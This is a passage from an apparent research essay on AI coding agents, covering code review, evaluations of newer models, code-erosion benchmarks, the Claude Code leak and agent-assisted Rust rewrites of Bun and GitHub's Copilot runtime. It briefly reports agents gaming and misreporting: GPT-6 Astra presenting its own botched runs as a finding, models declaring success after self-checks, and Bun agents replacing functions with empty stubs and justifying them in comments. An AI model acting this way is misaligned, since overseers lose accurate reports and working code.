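The way the company reviewed code had changed a great deal in the meantime, however:

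| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. They coped mostly by approving more changes without comment. Unlike METR's maintainers, who were paid to read each change properly, they often had no time to do so. The company's developers could also correct an agent's work before submitting it. These two differences probably explain much of the gap between the acceptance rates. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging than comparable changes, and received about 9 percent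 more comments.

The low revert rate is also harder to interpret when fewer people read the code. A team reverts a change when somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that removing it is easier than repairing it. With fewer readers, fewer problems come to light before users run into them. Once other code depends on a faulty change, developers will usually write a fix instead, which doesn't count as a revert. Bug fixes per developer did grow faster than new features, 2.6 times against 2.1 times, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two, which is mildly reassuring.

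The growing volume of code matters too. Pull requests rose an estimated 1.8 times and reverts per developer an estimated 1.4 times, so developers on average undid more changes even though the share of changes reverted fell.

A revert rate is also a very poor measure of internal quality. Nobody reverts a change because it types 15 in one more place or treats an empty token as a missing one, and such code may cause no trouble until long after the study has ended. Many security flaws can go unnoticed for just as long. He and colleagues accept that their measures cover a short period and miss maintainability, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. They also cite Popescu and colleagues, who studied agents' contributions to public projects and found that agent-written code "churns more", meaning that later edits replace more of it.

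The company was also unusually well suited to using AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and it had many new repositories, the separate collections of code that make up its products. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The results are therefore weakest for old, complicated systems, where a careless change might do the most damage.

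### Have newer models closed the gap?

In November 2026, METR published measurements of much stronger models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. These models meet a professional standard much of the time on work that a test can fully check.

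Models did less well where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are also improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

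How companies train models helps explain the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its output succeeds, which is easiest when a computer can check the output. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Programming includes both kinds of work, since a computer can easily check whether a function returns the right answer but not whether the program needed that function.

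Epoch AI also graded models on its own regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, using the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October 2026 the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

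The models did better at clearly defined jobs, including coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. The experiment had run, so only someone who asked whether the result made sense would have caught the error. But Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch has since partly automated that step.

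A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Firms therefore have good reason to try models on their own work before trusting benchmark scores. The models also tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better work by people. If AI reviewers share that preference when they read code, they will be poor substitutes for the human reviewers that the company in the pull request study was replacing.

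These results come from one organisation grading research work by its own standards, and a firm that builds booking systems might be easier to satisfy. But AI companies see a similar gap in their own work. Newsroom America also mentions OpenAI's report that its models do worse on real tasks set by employees than on the tidier tasks in METR's original collection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress, and the internal figures come from research work, so the ratios probably exaggerate the gap for everyday business software.

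Current models can reliably write much of the code that tests can verify, including jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evidence that their code survives in use is encouraging, but it covers only months, mostly at one company and with models that are no longer the best. Current models still do not reliably produce work that a demanding expert would accept without changes. The gap in code review is probably narrower than the 24 points METR measured, because newer models have improved at both coding and judgment. But the maintainers in METR's study never saw code from those models, so any figure for the current gap would be a guess. For now, an agent alone can often produce working code, but a firm that wants code its best programmers would approve still has to pay for some of their time.

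## Does the inner quality of code matter if AI maintains it?

Agents can often produce code that works but that an expert would reject in review. Many of the expert's objections are that the code will be hard for the next person to change, but the next change may now be made by another agent. In February 2026, David Copeland argued in *The Death of the Software Craftsman* that if an AI tool could correctly make any change to any system, programmers could treat the system as a black box and stop caring about its structure.

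This black-box argument works only if the agent can handle any system. If the agent fails more often or costs more to run on tangled code, a firm that relies on it still has a reason to pay for good structure.

In October, Copeland (2026) argued in *Why Even Write Code in a Professional Context?* that anyone who still thinks structure matters can write their firm's standards into the AI's instructions and use a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, as a pass-or-fail check. Code that fails goes back to the AI. He also doubts that compliance matters much. In his experience, a team creates most of its value by turning down worthless projects and requirements, and "quality" mostly means familiarity, because shared naming and layout make code recognisable to people who did not write it.

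### Do agents work better in clean code?

The most direct test is to give an agent the same task in two versions of a program that differ only in tidiness. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six such pairs. Both versions in each pair do the same things and pass the same or nearly the same tests. For three pairs, AI agents degraded a tidy program into something a team without code review might have written, duplicating logic and adding code that did nothing. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy program. In one pair, the code checker SonarQube counted 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one.

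Claude Code, an agent running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version, for a total of 660 attempts. The instructions described what the program should do but named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Its work passed nearly the same share of the hidden tests in both versions, 91.3 percent in the cleaner code and 92.1 percent in the messier code. But the agent needed less effort in the cleaner code, where it read 7 percent fewer tokens, the short chunks of text by which AI companies charge, and wrote 8 percent fewer. It also returned 34 percent less often to files it had already edited.

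Nearly all of the saving came from tasks that involved several modules, where the agent read 11 percent fewer tokens in the cleaner version. The cleanup saved nothing in tasks centred on one dense piece of code. Cleaning such code usually means splitting a long function into many short ones, which gave the agent more places to look. In one program, the cleanup replaced two very long functions with short ones that each called about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35 percent fewer tokens. In another, the cleanup left the central logic alone and added helpers around it, and the agent read 8 percent more tokens.

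Excluding six control tasks, the cleaner version took fewer input tokens in 16 tasks and more in 11. Across ten attempts at the same task in the same code, the most expensive typically cost two and a half times as much as the cheapest. A firm would therefore struggle to notice a 7 percent saving on any single job, but might notice it on a yearly bill.

This is a very small effect for the economics of craftsmanship. In the invented cost example, where the quick version cost 60 percent more to change, careful work paid for itself after 17 changes. If messy code made each change only 8 percent more expensive, careful work would take 125 changes to pay for itself.

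Weaker models seem to need clean code more. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to tidy up 5,000 short Python programs written for programming contests, then ran each program's tests to see whether it still worked. Half of the programs were "healthy", with a score of at least 9 on CodeHealth, the ten-point scale that *Code Red* also used. All five mid-sized models broke healthy programs less often than the others. The best model kept 81 percent of the healthy programs working, compared with 72 percent of the others.

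Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the experiment, preserved 87 percent of healthy programs and 84 percent of unhealthy ones. Inside the agent Claude Code, the same model preserved 96 and 95 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 1,000 programs, these comparisons could have missed a real gap of a few percentage points, and Claude Code succeeded partly by making cautious changes, often just renaming variables and adjusting the layout. Contest programs of about a hundred lines also differ greatly from business software. Even so, these results are consistent with the minimal-pair experiment, in which a newer Sonnet model handled messy code at a small extra cost.

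The extra cost of unhealthy code looks bigger when agents review it. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran 465 agent-written pull requests through four reviewing agents and one that fixed what they found. They repeated this with three different models. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with a 3.5 to 6.1 percent lower token cost, depending on the model. This implies a token cost roughly 22 to 35 percent lower for a typical healthy pull request, scoring 9.7, than for a typical unhealthy one, scoring 2.8. The agents took more turns to review unhealthy code but did not write more comments about it.

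This study only observed existing pull requests, so it cannot establish that poor code quality made reviews take more effort. Once Gullstrand Heander and colleagues accounted for file size, the link with CodeHealth disappeared. They think bad code takes more effort to review because it tends to sit in big files. But big files may take more effort to read however well they are written. In that case, a firm that wanted to reduce review effort would do better to split up its largest files than to pursue a higher CodeHealth score.

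The people behind these studies have a commercial interest in firms believing that agents need clean code. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* has two authors from CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, and the review study has one. The findings that go against this interest are therefore the most convincing. SonarSource's staff found that cleaner code did not help a capable agent succeed, and CodeScene's found no significant benefit for the strongest model they tried.

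### Does code written by agents get worse over time?

A little extra work per change could become a lot if each change leaves the code messier. The experiments above could not detect this, because each attempt started from the same code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents keep building on their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later steps, the agent must make the tool handle other programming languages, search for structural patterns and correct what it finds. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite a lot of it.

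At each step the agent sees only the new requirements and the code it has already written, not the tests or its earlier conversations. The requirements describe what the program should do and leave its internal design entirely to the agent.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion captures the tendency to keep stuffing new logic into functions that are already complicated. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every decision the function makes. Each function gets a "mass":

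mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is then the share of the total mass that sits in complicated functions:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 12, and two functions of 25 lines each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120, and the small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each. Erosion is 120 ÷ 160, or 0.75. If a programmer splits the large function into four pieces that all stay below the threshold, erosion drops to zero, even if the program still makes the same decisions.

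Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77 percent of the runs and verbosity during 75.5 percent. The average program began with about four functions with a complexity of 10 or more and ended with 24. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, with separate, nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options. A careful programmer would have written that logic once and reused it.

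Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to the histories of 473 Python projects on GitHub to compare the agents' code with people's. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, against 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. Erosion increased in 53 percent of the human projects, but the agents' erosion grew by 0.026 a step, five times the typical human rate.

That last comparison is less fair to the agents than it looks. Erosion is measured as a share of the whole program, so one bad function can greatly change the score of a small new program while barely affecting that of a large, established project. The agents also had no instructions about quality, only instructions to solve the problem and keep track of the outside code they used.

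Comparisons of ordinary pull requests show smaller differences. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes from five coding agents with changes from people. Who wrote the code accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in how deeply it was nested and how often it branched, about 5 percent of the variation in maintainability problems, and about 10 percent of the variation in comments. Claude Code wrote the most deeply nested code, but it also submitted much larger changes. The typical change contained no comments, whether it came from Codex, Devin or a person. No agent was best or worst on every measure, so it is misleading to treat "agent code" as a single category.

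Newer models have improved on some of these measures. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard for the benchmark, *SlopCode Bench*, includes several models released since the original paper, but not Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A step counts as solved only if the program passes all of its tests, including those from earlier steps. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers.

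| Model and effort setting | Steps solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
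| Human projects, average | n/a | 0.34 | 0.19 | n/a |

At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra produces code that is less redundant than that of the average human project. Erosion has hardly improved since GPT 5.5, and it is still well above the human average for every model in the table. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse with each step.

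The table also shows that Opus 5.5 costs four times as much to run at the extra high setting as at medium. Its code is considerably better organised at the higher setting, but it solves slightly fewer steps. A firm that judges agents only by whether their code passes tests would therefore choose medium and get the messier program.

It isn't clear why models write so much. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, suggests that training may be partly responsible. Some models learn from automated judges that tend to favour longer answers. A flaw in a common training method can also lengthen answers, especially wrong ones. Researchers have not directly studied how either effect changes code quality.

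### Can instructions and automatic checks keep code clean?

Researchers have tested each of the two parts of Copeland's October reply. Orlanski and colleagues tried instructions alone. One version of their prompt listed bad habits for the agent to avoid, and another made the agent write a plan before coding.

The list of bad habits improved the code immediately. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is better than the average human project, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But in most cases the code still got worse from step to step at about the same rate as before. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the course of the problems with the list. The two prompts also raised the cost of each step by 12 percent on average, and GPT 5.5 solved 9.2 percent of steps with the list, down from 14.8 percent without it.

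Starting with better code still helps. At the average growth of 0.026 per step, GPT 5.5's code would take about eleven steps to lose its advantage of 0.28, and the longest problems in the benchmark have only eight steps. Software that a firm keeps for years will go through far more changes than that.

Adding an automatic checker works much better. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the code every time an agent changed it. If a function's complexity went above 6, the agent received a short message naming the function and asking the agent to reduce its complexity. For comparison, other agents received equally frequent reminders about quality without any measurements.

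On SlopCodeBench, the complexity reports almost eliminated erosion. With reminders only, three of the four models ended with erosion of 0.43, 0.53 and 0.70. With the reports, all three ended below 0.01. The fourth model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was already down to 0.05 with reminders alone. With the reports, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every step, whereas written instructions had only delayed it.

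Some of this improvement was cosmetic. As the worked example showed, an agent can bring erosion to zero by cutting a long function into pieces. Chapados and colleagues tested for this by merging functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For the three models with the most erosion, only 8 to 18 percent of the improvement remained. Total branching in their programs also fell by 14 to 21 percent, so the agents had done more than move code around. But in Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks on dense code, this kind of cleanup, splitting functions, saved the agent no work, so a much better erosion score may not make the next change any easier.

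The checker also did little to improve old code. When agents updated existing projects, whose original code had an average erosion of 0.33, its reports improved the score by only a few thousandths. The reports covered only functions the agent had just changed, and most of the code in those projects was already there. A firm with a tangled old system would have to pay for a separate cleanup.

Copeland is therefore right about any standard that a program can measure, at least for new code. Other standards are harder to automate. Doernenburg's agent used an empty string to mean that there was no access token, which added hardly any complexity, so a complexity checker would not have flagged it. A checker could flag the number 15 in the flight-delay program as unexplained, but the agent could pass the check by giving the number a different name in each of the three places. If a customer then asked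 for a twenty-minute threshold, the change would be as awkward as before. Someone who understands the program has to notice that the three numbers are the same threshold.

### Messy code or broken code?

Agents' code gets messier, but this barely hinders a capable agent, so their poor results on long sequences of changes need another explanation. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine leading models on 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that built on the agent's own earlier code. The models often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. When they failed, they often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

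Later steps may be harder, so a falling success rate doesn't prove that the earlier code caused the failures. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own. Since the task and the tests were the same both times, any consistent difference in results had to come from the starting code.

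The experiment included 1,996 pairs of attempts across five coding systems and two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code. If the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, their success rate fell by 14 points, from 33.6 to 19.6 percent.

Pan and colleagues then found that the agent's starting code already failed at least one of those earlier tests in 68 percent of cases. Sometimes the agent had produced no usable change at the earlier stage, and sometimes its code ran but gave wrong results. Agents almost never repaired these failures; only 1.9 percent of the attempts that began with them ended with every test passing. Inherited faults also interfered with new work. In one case, the agent wrote faulty logic for its first task, reused it in the second, and failed. When it started from the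 developers' version instead, it solved the second task.

When the agent's earlier code passed all the tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents then succeeded 56.6 percent of the time from their own code and 54.3 percent of the time from the developers', a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they succeeded from both starting points, they also used about the same number of tokens. Pan and colleagues looked for signs of technical debt, such as unusually long changes or changes that affected many other parts of the program, but none predicted when an agent's own code would hold it back.

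This is the best evidence so far for the black-box argument. It suggests that agents make their own later work harder mainly by leaving behind code that doesn't work, and that badly organised code causes them little trouble if it works.

Structure did seem to matter in individual cases. One task asked the agent to make a scheduling program run under a newer version of Python. The human developer defined the affected names once for the whole module, while the agent corrected only the places that the task needed. The agent later solved another task when it started from the developer's version, but failed when it started from its own. In other cases, which roughly balanced these, the agent did better with its own code, partly because it had already worked on the functions that the next task needed.

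The result also depends on the tests. The agents never saw the tests Pan and colleagues used for grading, so they had no direct warning that they had broken something. A firm that keeps thorough tests alongside its code would catch many of these faults before the next change. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests still pass before treating a change as finished. Tests are invisible to users, and writing good ones has always been part of careful work. A firm that relies on agents would probably get better value from spending on tests than on elegant code.

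### What would reconcile the results

In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues measured how tangled the code became, while Pan and colleagues measured whether the next change worked. Their seemingly conflicting results can both be right if today's agents are good at working in tangled code. The checker experiment supports this reading. Chapados and colleagues removed nearly all the erosion from programs in SlopCodeBench, yet the agents did not pass detectably more tests. With the complexity and test-coverage reports combined, they may have passed slightly fewer. If erosion had been the main cause of the agents' failures, removing it should have helped. Chapados and colleagues point out that many failures come from misread requirements and overlooked cases, which can happen in simple code.

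Another possibility is that the harm appears only in larger programs. The typical project in Pan and colleagues' study had 1,744 lines, few enough for an agent to read in one go, and each sequence had only three changes. Cunningham's 1992 warning was about large amounts of immature code. In a million-line program, an agent has to search for the relevant parts, and it depends on clear names and sensible module boundaries to find them. Trivedi and Schmitt's results give some support to this idea, since clean code saved the most when a task crossed several modules and when the agent could search for a well-named function.

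Chapados and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question. Agents would build programs with and without feedback on quality, then work through a long series of change requests. If Copeland is right, later changes should cost about the same and succeed equally often in both sets. If structure still matters, the programs built without feedback should fall further behind as changes accumulate, as in Fowler's graph of design stamina.

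In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a different long-term comparison. They will have agents redo fixes that human developers made before 2021, and estimate how technical debt would have built up over successive releases with each set of fixes. They have published the design but no results. They chose their three models in March 2026, so the findings will describe agents that are already some way behind the best.

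### Who maintains agent-written code now

All of this assumes that AI maintains the code, and so far it mostly doesn't. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people make almost nine in ten of the later commits, or saved changes, that modify code written by agents. Some of those people may have used AI tools, but messy code will still slow down anyone who has to understand it before approving or directing an agent's change.

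The same study shows that statistics on how long AI code lasts vary widely with the project and the method of measurement. In one project, later changes modified 17 percent of the lines that agents wrote under human supervision and 93 percent of the lines that people wrote. In another, the figures were 73 percent and 1 percent. Code from one agent, Devin, could look longer-lasting or shorter-lived than human code, depending on the method. These differences are a reason to be cautious about Popescu and colleagues' finding that agent-written code "churns more."

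As long as people make most of the changes, the older evidence on messy code still applies to most of a firm's maintenance. If people make nine changes in ten, at the pre-AI costs in the invented example, and an agent makes the tenth, careful work that costs an extra 50 pays for itself after about 19 changes. That is close to the original 17 and far below the 125 for a program that only agents maintain.

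## Do products with rough code lose customers?

Buyers can't see the internal quality of software, so they almost never choose a product for its code, as people who think craftsmanship has lost its commercial value often point out. Rough code matters to a firm if it causes enough visible trouble, such as crashes or missing features, to make customers leave. Outsiders can rarely check whether it does, because most firms keep the source code of their commercial products secret. In March 2026, however, Anthropic accidentally published the code of one of its most successful products.

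### The Claude Code leak

According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a routine update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, included an internal debugging file that pointed to an archive of the program's full source code. The archive held about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. Within hours, developers had copied the code to GitHub and were analysing it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, the leak exposed the "harness", the software around the AI model that directs how it uses other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. The model itself was not exposed.

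Programmers were especially curious because AI had written so much of it. In December 2025 Boris Cherny, the lead engineer, had announced that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to the product over the previous thirty days. These came to 259 pull requests and 40,000 added lines.

A hostile essay, techtrenches.dev's *The Snake That Ate Itself*, collects what readers disliked about the code. One function was 3,167 lines long, with 486 branch points and code nested twelve levels deep. It ran the agent's main loop, limited the rate of requests, loaded plugins and did several other jobs, and one reader thought it should have been eight to ten modules. The function has a mass of about 27,000 by the formula Orlanski and colleagues use to measure erosion, compared with 120 for the long function in the worked example.

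Readers also mocked Anthropic, a company that sells language models, for detecting users' frustration by searching their messages for swear words and words like "horrible". This is a weak example of poor craftsmanship, because a word search is much faster and cheaper than using a model, and an occasional mistake probably does little harm.

A comment in the code was more embarrassing because it recorded that in 1,279 sessions an automatic process had failed at least 50 times in a row, wasting about 250,000 calls to Anthropic's servers every day. The essay says that three lines of code would have fixed the fault and accuses Anthropic of knowingly shipping it. A programmer could equally have written such a precise comment to explain the fix, but the fault had reached customers either way. Some of the essay's numbers are also inconsistent, since it gives three files a combined 100,000 lines but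 puts the whole core of the program at 64,464.

Anthropic told Axios that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and exposed no customer data. Cherny said the team had made a mistake in a manual step of the release, and proposed more automation, with Claude checking the results. The same mistake would have exposed tidy code just as easily, so the leak is little evidence of the dangers of messy code. According to the essay, Anthropic never responded to the criticism of the code.

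The product was popular despite all this. Nolan described it as perhaps Anthropic's most popular product, with "soaring adoption rates from large enterprises", but gave no sales figures. In July, more than three months after the leak, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it seemed to be running on millions of devices. If customers left because of what the leak revealed, they were too few to notice.

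### What one success can prove

Customers adopted Claude Code quickly even though its code was rough, so rough code does not always stop a product from succeeding. An early version was already in use in February 2025, which counts against the belief that tangled code ruins every product within months. People often go further and conclude that code quality makes no difference to sales, but a single example can't establish that.

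People chose to discuss Claude Code because it was successful. Suppose 10 percent of products with neat code succeed, but only 5 percent of those with rough code. Out of 1,000 rough products, 50 would still succeed, and anyone who looked only at those 50 would think rough code was harmless. A fair comparison would include the failures, whose code hardly anyone reads. *Code Red* compared good and bad code, but not by how many customers the products kept. This objection weakens the argument from Claude Code, but it doesn't show that rough code reduces sales.

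Another possibility is that customers tolerate weak software to get a strong model. Nolan reports that at least some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness and that competitors could learn from it, which is some evidence that the model is not the only attraction. But competitors might want the harness's features and its instructions to the model, which could be excellent even in badly organised code. To find out whether customers accept rough code only for the sake of the model, someone would have to offer the same model in a neat harness and a rough one. In the meantime, a firm that sells booking software should be wary of copying Anthropic, because it has no scarce model to make up for faults in its software.

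Early growth can also hide maintenance costs, though the evidence for this is mixed. Cherny's 259 pull requests in thirty days come to almost nine a day, so tangled code clearly had not stopped his work. This fits the experiments in which capable agents lost little by working in messy code. But the wasted server calls were a cost, and the essay cites a user's report that Claude Code took up 36.5 gigabytes of memory on a machine with 18. The essay argues that Anthropic makes up for its technical debt with money and computing power instead of fixing the code. It predicts that this will stop working when money is tighter, which may be right but has not happened yet.

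The objection about outages has the least evidence. The essay reports eight outages in one month, but it gives no source and does not link any of them to the quality of the code. Claude Code also depends on Anthropic's servers, so a server failure would interrupt it even if its code were perfect.

Rough code might still have been a sensible choice for Claude Code even if every objection were correct. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Claude Code began as a quick side project of Cherny's. Under the options model of Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, a quick build is often the better choice for a project with such uncertain prospects.

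### Two large rewrites

Programmers have traditionally thought rewriting a large program was a terrible idea. In 2000 Joel Spolsky, a well-known writer on software, called it the worst strategic mistake a software company can make and said it had harmed the browser maker Netscape. During a rewrite, engineers spend months or years reproducing what customers already have.

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript and TypeScript, including Claude Code. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a programming language called Zig, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Kelley, who created Zig, was unimpressed by the code. He recalled Sumner's "beginner energy" in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), and *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) quotes him calling the code "Hacks on top of hacks". Yet users were downloading Bun more than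 22 million times a month.

Problems inside Bun's code did hurt its users by causing crashes and memory leaks, in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that programmers had to work out by hand where to release each piece of memory, and they sometimes forgot to release it or released it twice. One leak lost about three megabytes every time a program used Bun to package code, so a server that did this constantly would eventually run out of memory. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

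Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to port Bun to Rust by hand, and that they could not improve or fix anything else during that time. He said the team would never have done it. In May 2026, he did the port in 11 days by supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once.

In a similar project, GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who directed most of the work, wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents existed.

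| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Rust version | about 780,000 lines | over 800,000 lines |
| Time to port | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Estimated time without AI | 3 engineers for a year | a whole team for one to two years |
| Method | everything at once | one component at a time |

Sumner could work so quickly largely because Bun already had thorough tests, which make more than a million checks on most platforms. They are written in TypeScript, so he could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. When he first ran them all on the company's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 did. He merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, after checking that none had been skipped. At least two other copies of Claude also looked for faults in each piece of code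 that one copy wrote, and they could see the change but not the reasoning behind it.

The agents still needed an expert in charge. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments justifying the workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

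Neither project relied on people reading all the new code. GitHub's port used 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Each averaged more than 6,000 lines of Rust, about a hundred times the median at the company that He and colleagues studied. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), no human read all 800,000 lines. Toub put in roughly three weeks of work. Toub and Sumner used their expertise mainly to decide how the agents should work and how to check the results.

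In both projects, the new program also only had to do what the old one did. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewrites unusually suitable for agents, whereas a new product has no existing version to copy. But an old program may do things that nobody wrote down or tested, and agents are likely to miss these.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting the service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Passing the tests was not enough, however, because users of a live system often depend on quirks that its tests don't cover. Anthropic therefore checked the new service against the old one, while teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

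These successes don't show that AI can design a large program well from scratch. Sumner kept Bun's existing structure so that his team would recognise the new code, and planned to tidy it later. If the Zig code was badly organised, most of the Rust code probably is too. The port mainly fixed one serious weakness, how Bun handled memory.

### How the rewrites have fared

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June 2026, and its typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds. "Otherwise, barely anyone noticed," Sumner wrote. Willison confirmed the switch by searching his copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust files.

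Bun's other users had to wait longer, until 20 August, for the first stable Rust release. Sumner had promised it for 7 July and then missed a string of dates. It came out more than fifteen weeks after he started the port, slightly longer than GitHub's whole project took. The delay may have come from the port, from the many new features in the same release, or from both.

Piirainen, a Bun user who wrote just before the release, complained about the delays and the more than 5,000 open pull requests. Over the previous month, one bot had made about twenty times as many commits as Sumner. Piirainen also quoted a user who was switching to another language because the team kept "stringing your users along". That user blamed broken promises, not the quality of the code.

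In *Bun 1.4*, the team's own announcement, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) reported that web servers needed 13 to 48 percent less memory with the stable release than before. Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8 to 2.5 percent. These gains did not all come from the port, since the team had also changed how Bun allocates memory and how often it cleans up. But the port did help the team fix memory leaks. After packaging the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory, while a preview of the new one was using 609.

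Critics doubt that the new code is as safe as Rust code should be. It contains about 13,000 uses of "unsafe", a keyword that lets programmers do things the compiler can't check. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* argues that translation is the easy part, and that checking or cleaning up this code may take much longer. Sumner anticipated this criticism, saying that only about 4 percent of the code is unsafe and that most unsafe blocks are single lines, such as calls to C libraries. His team plans to reduce the number of unsafe blocks, but some will always remain because Bun depends on those libraries.

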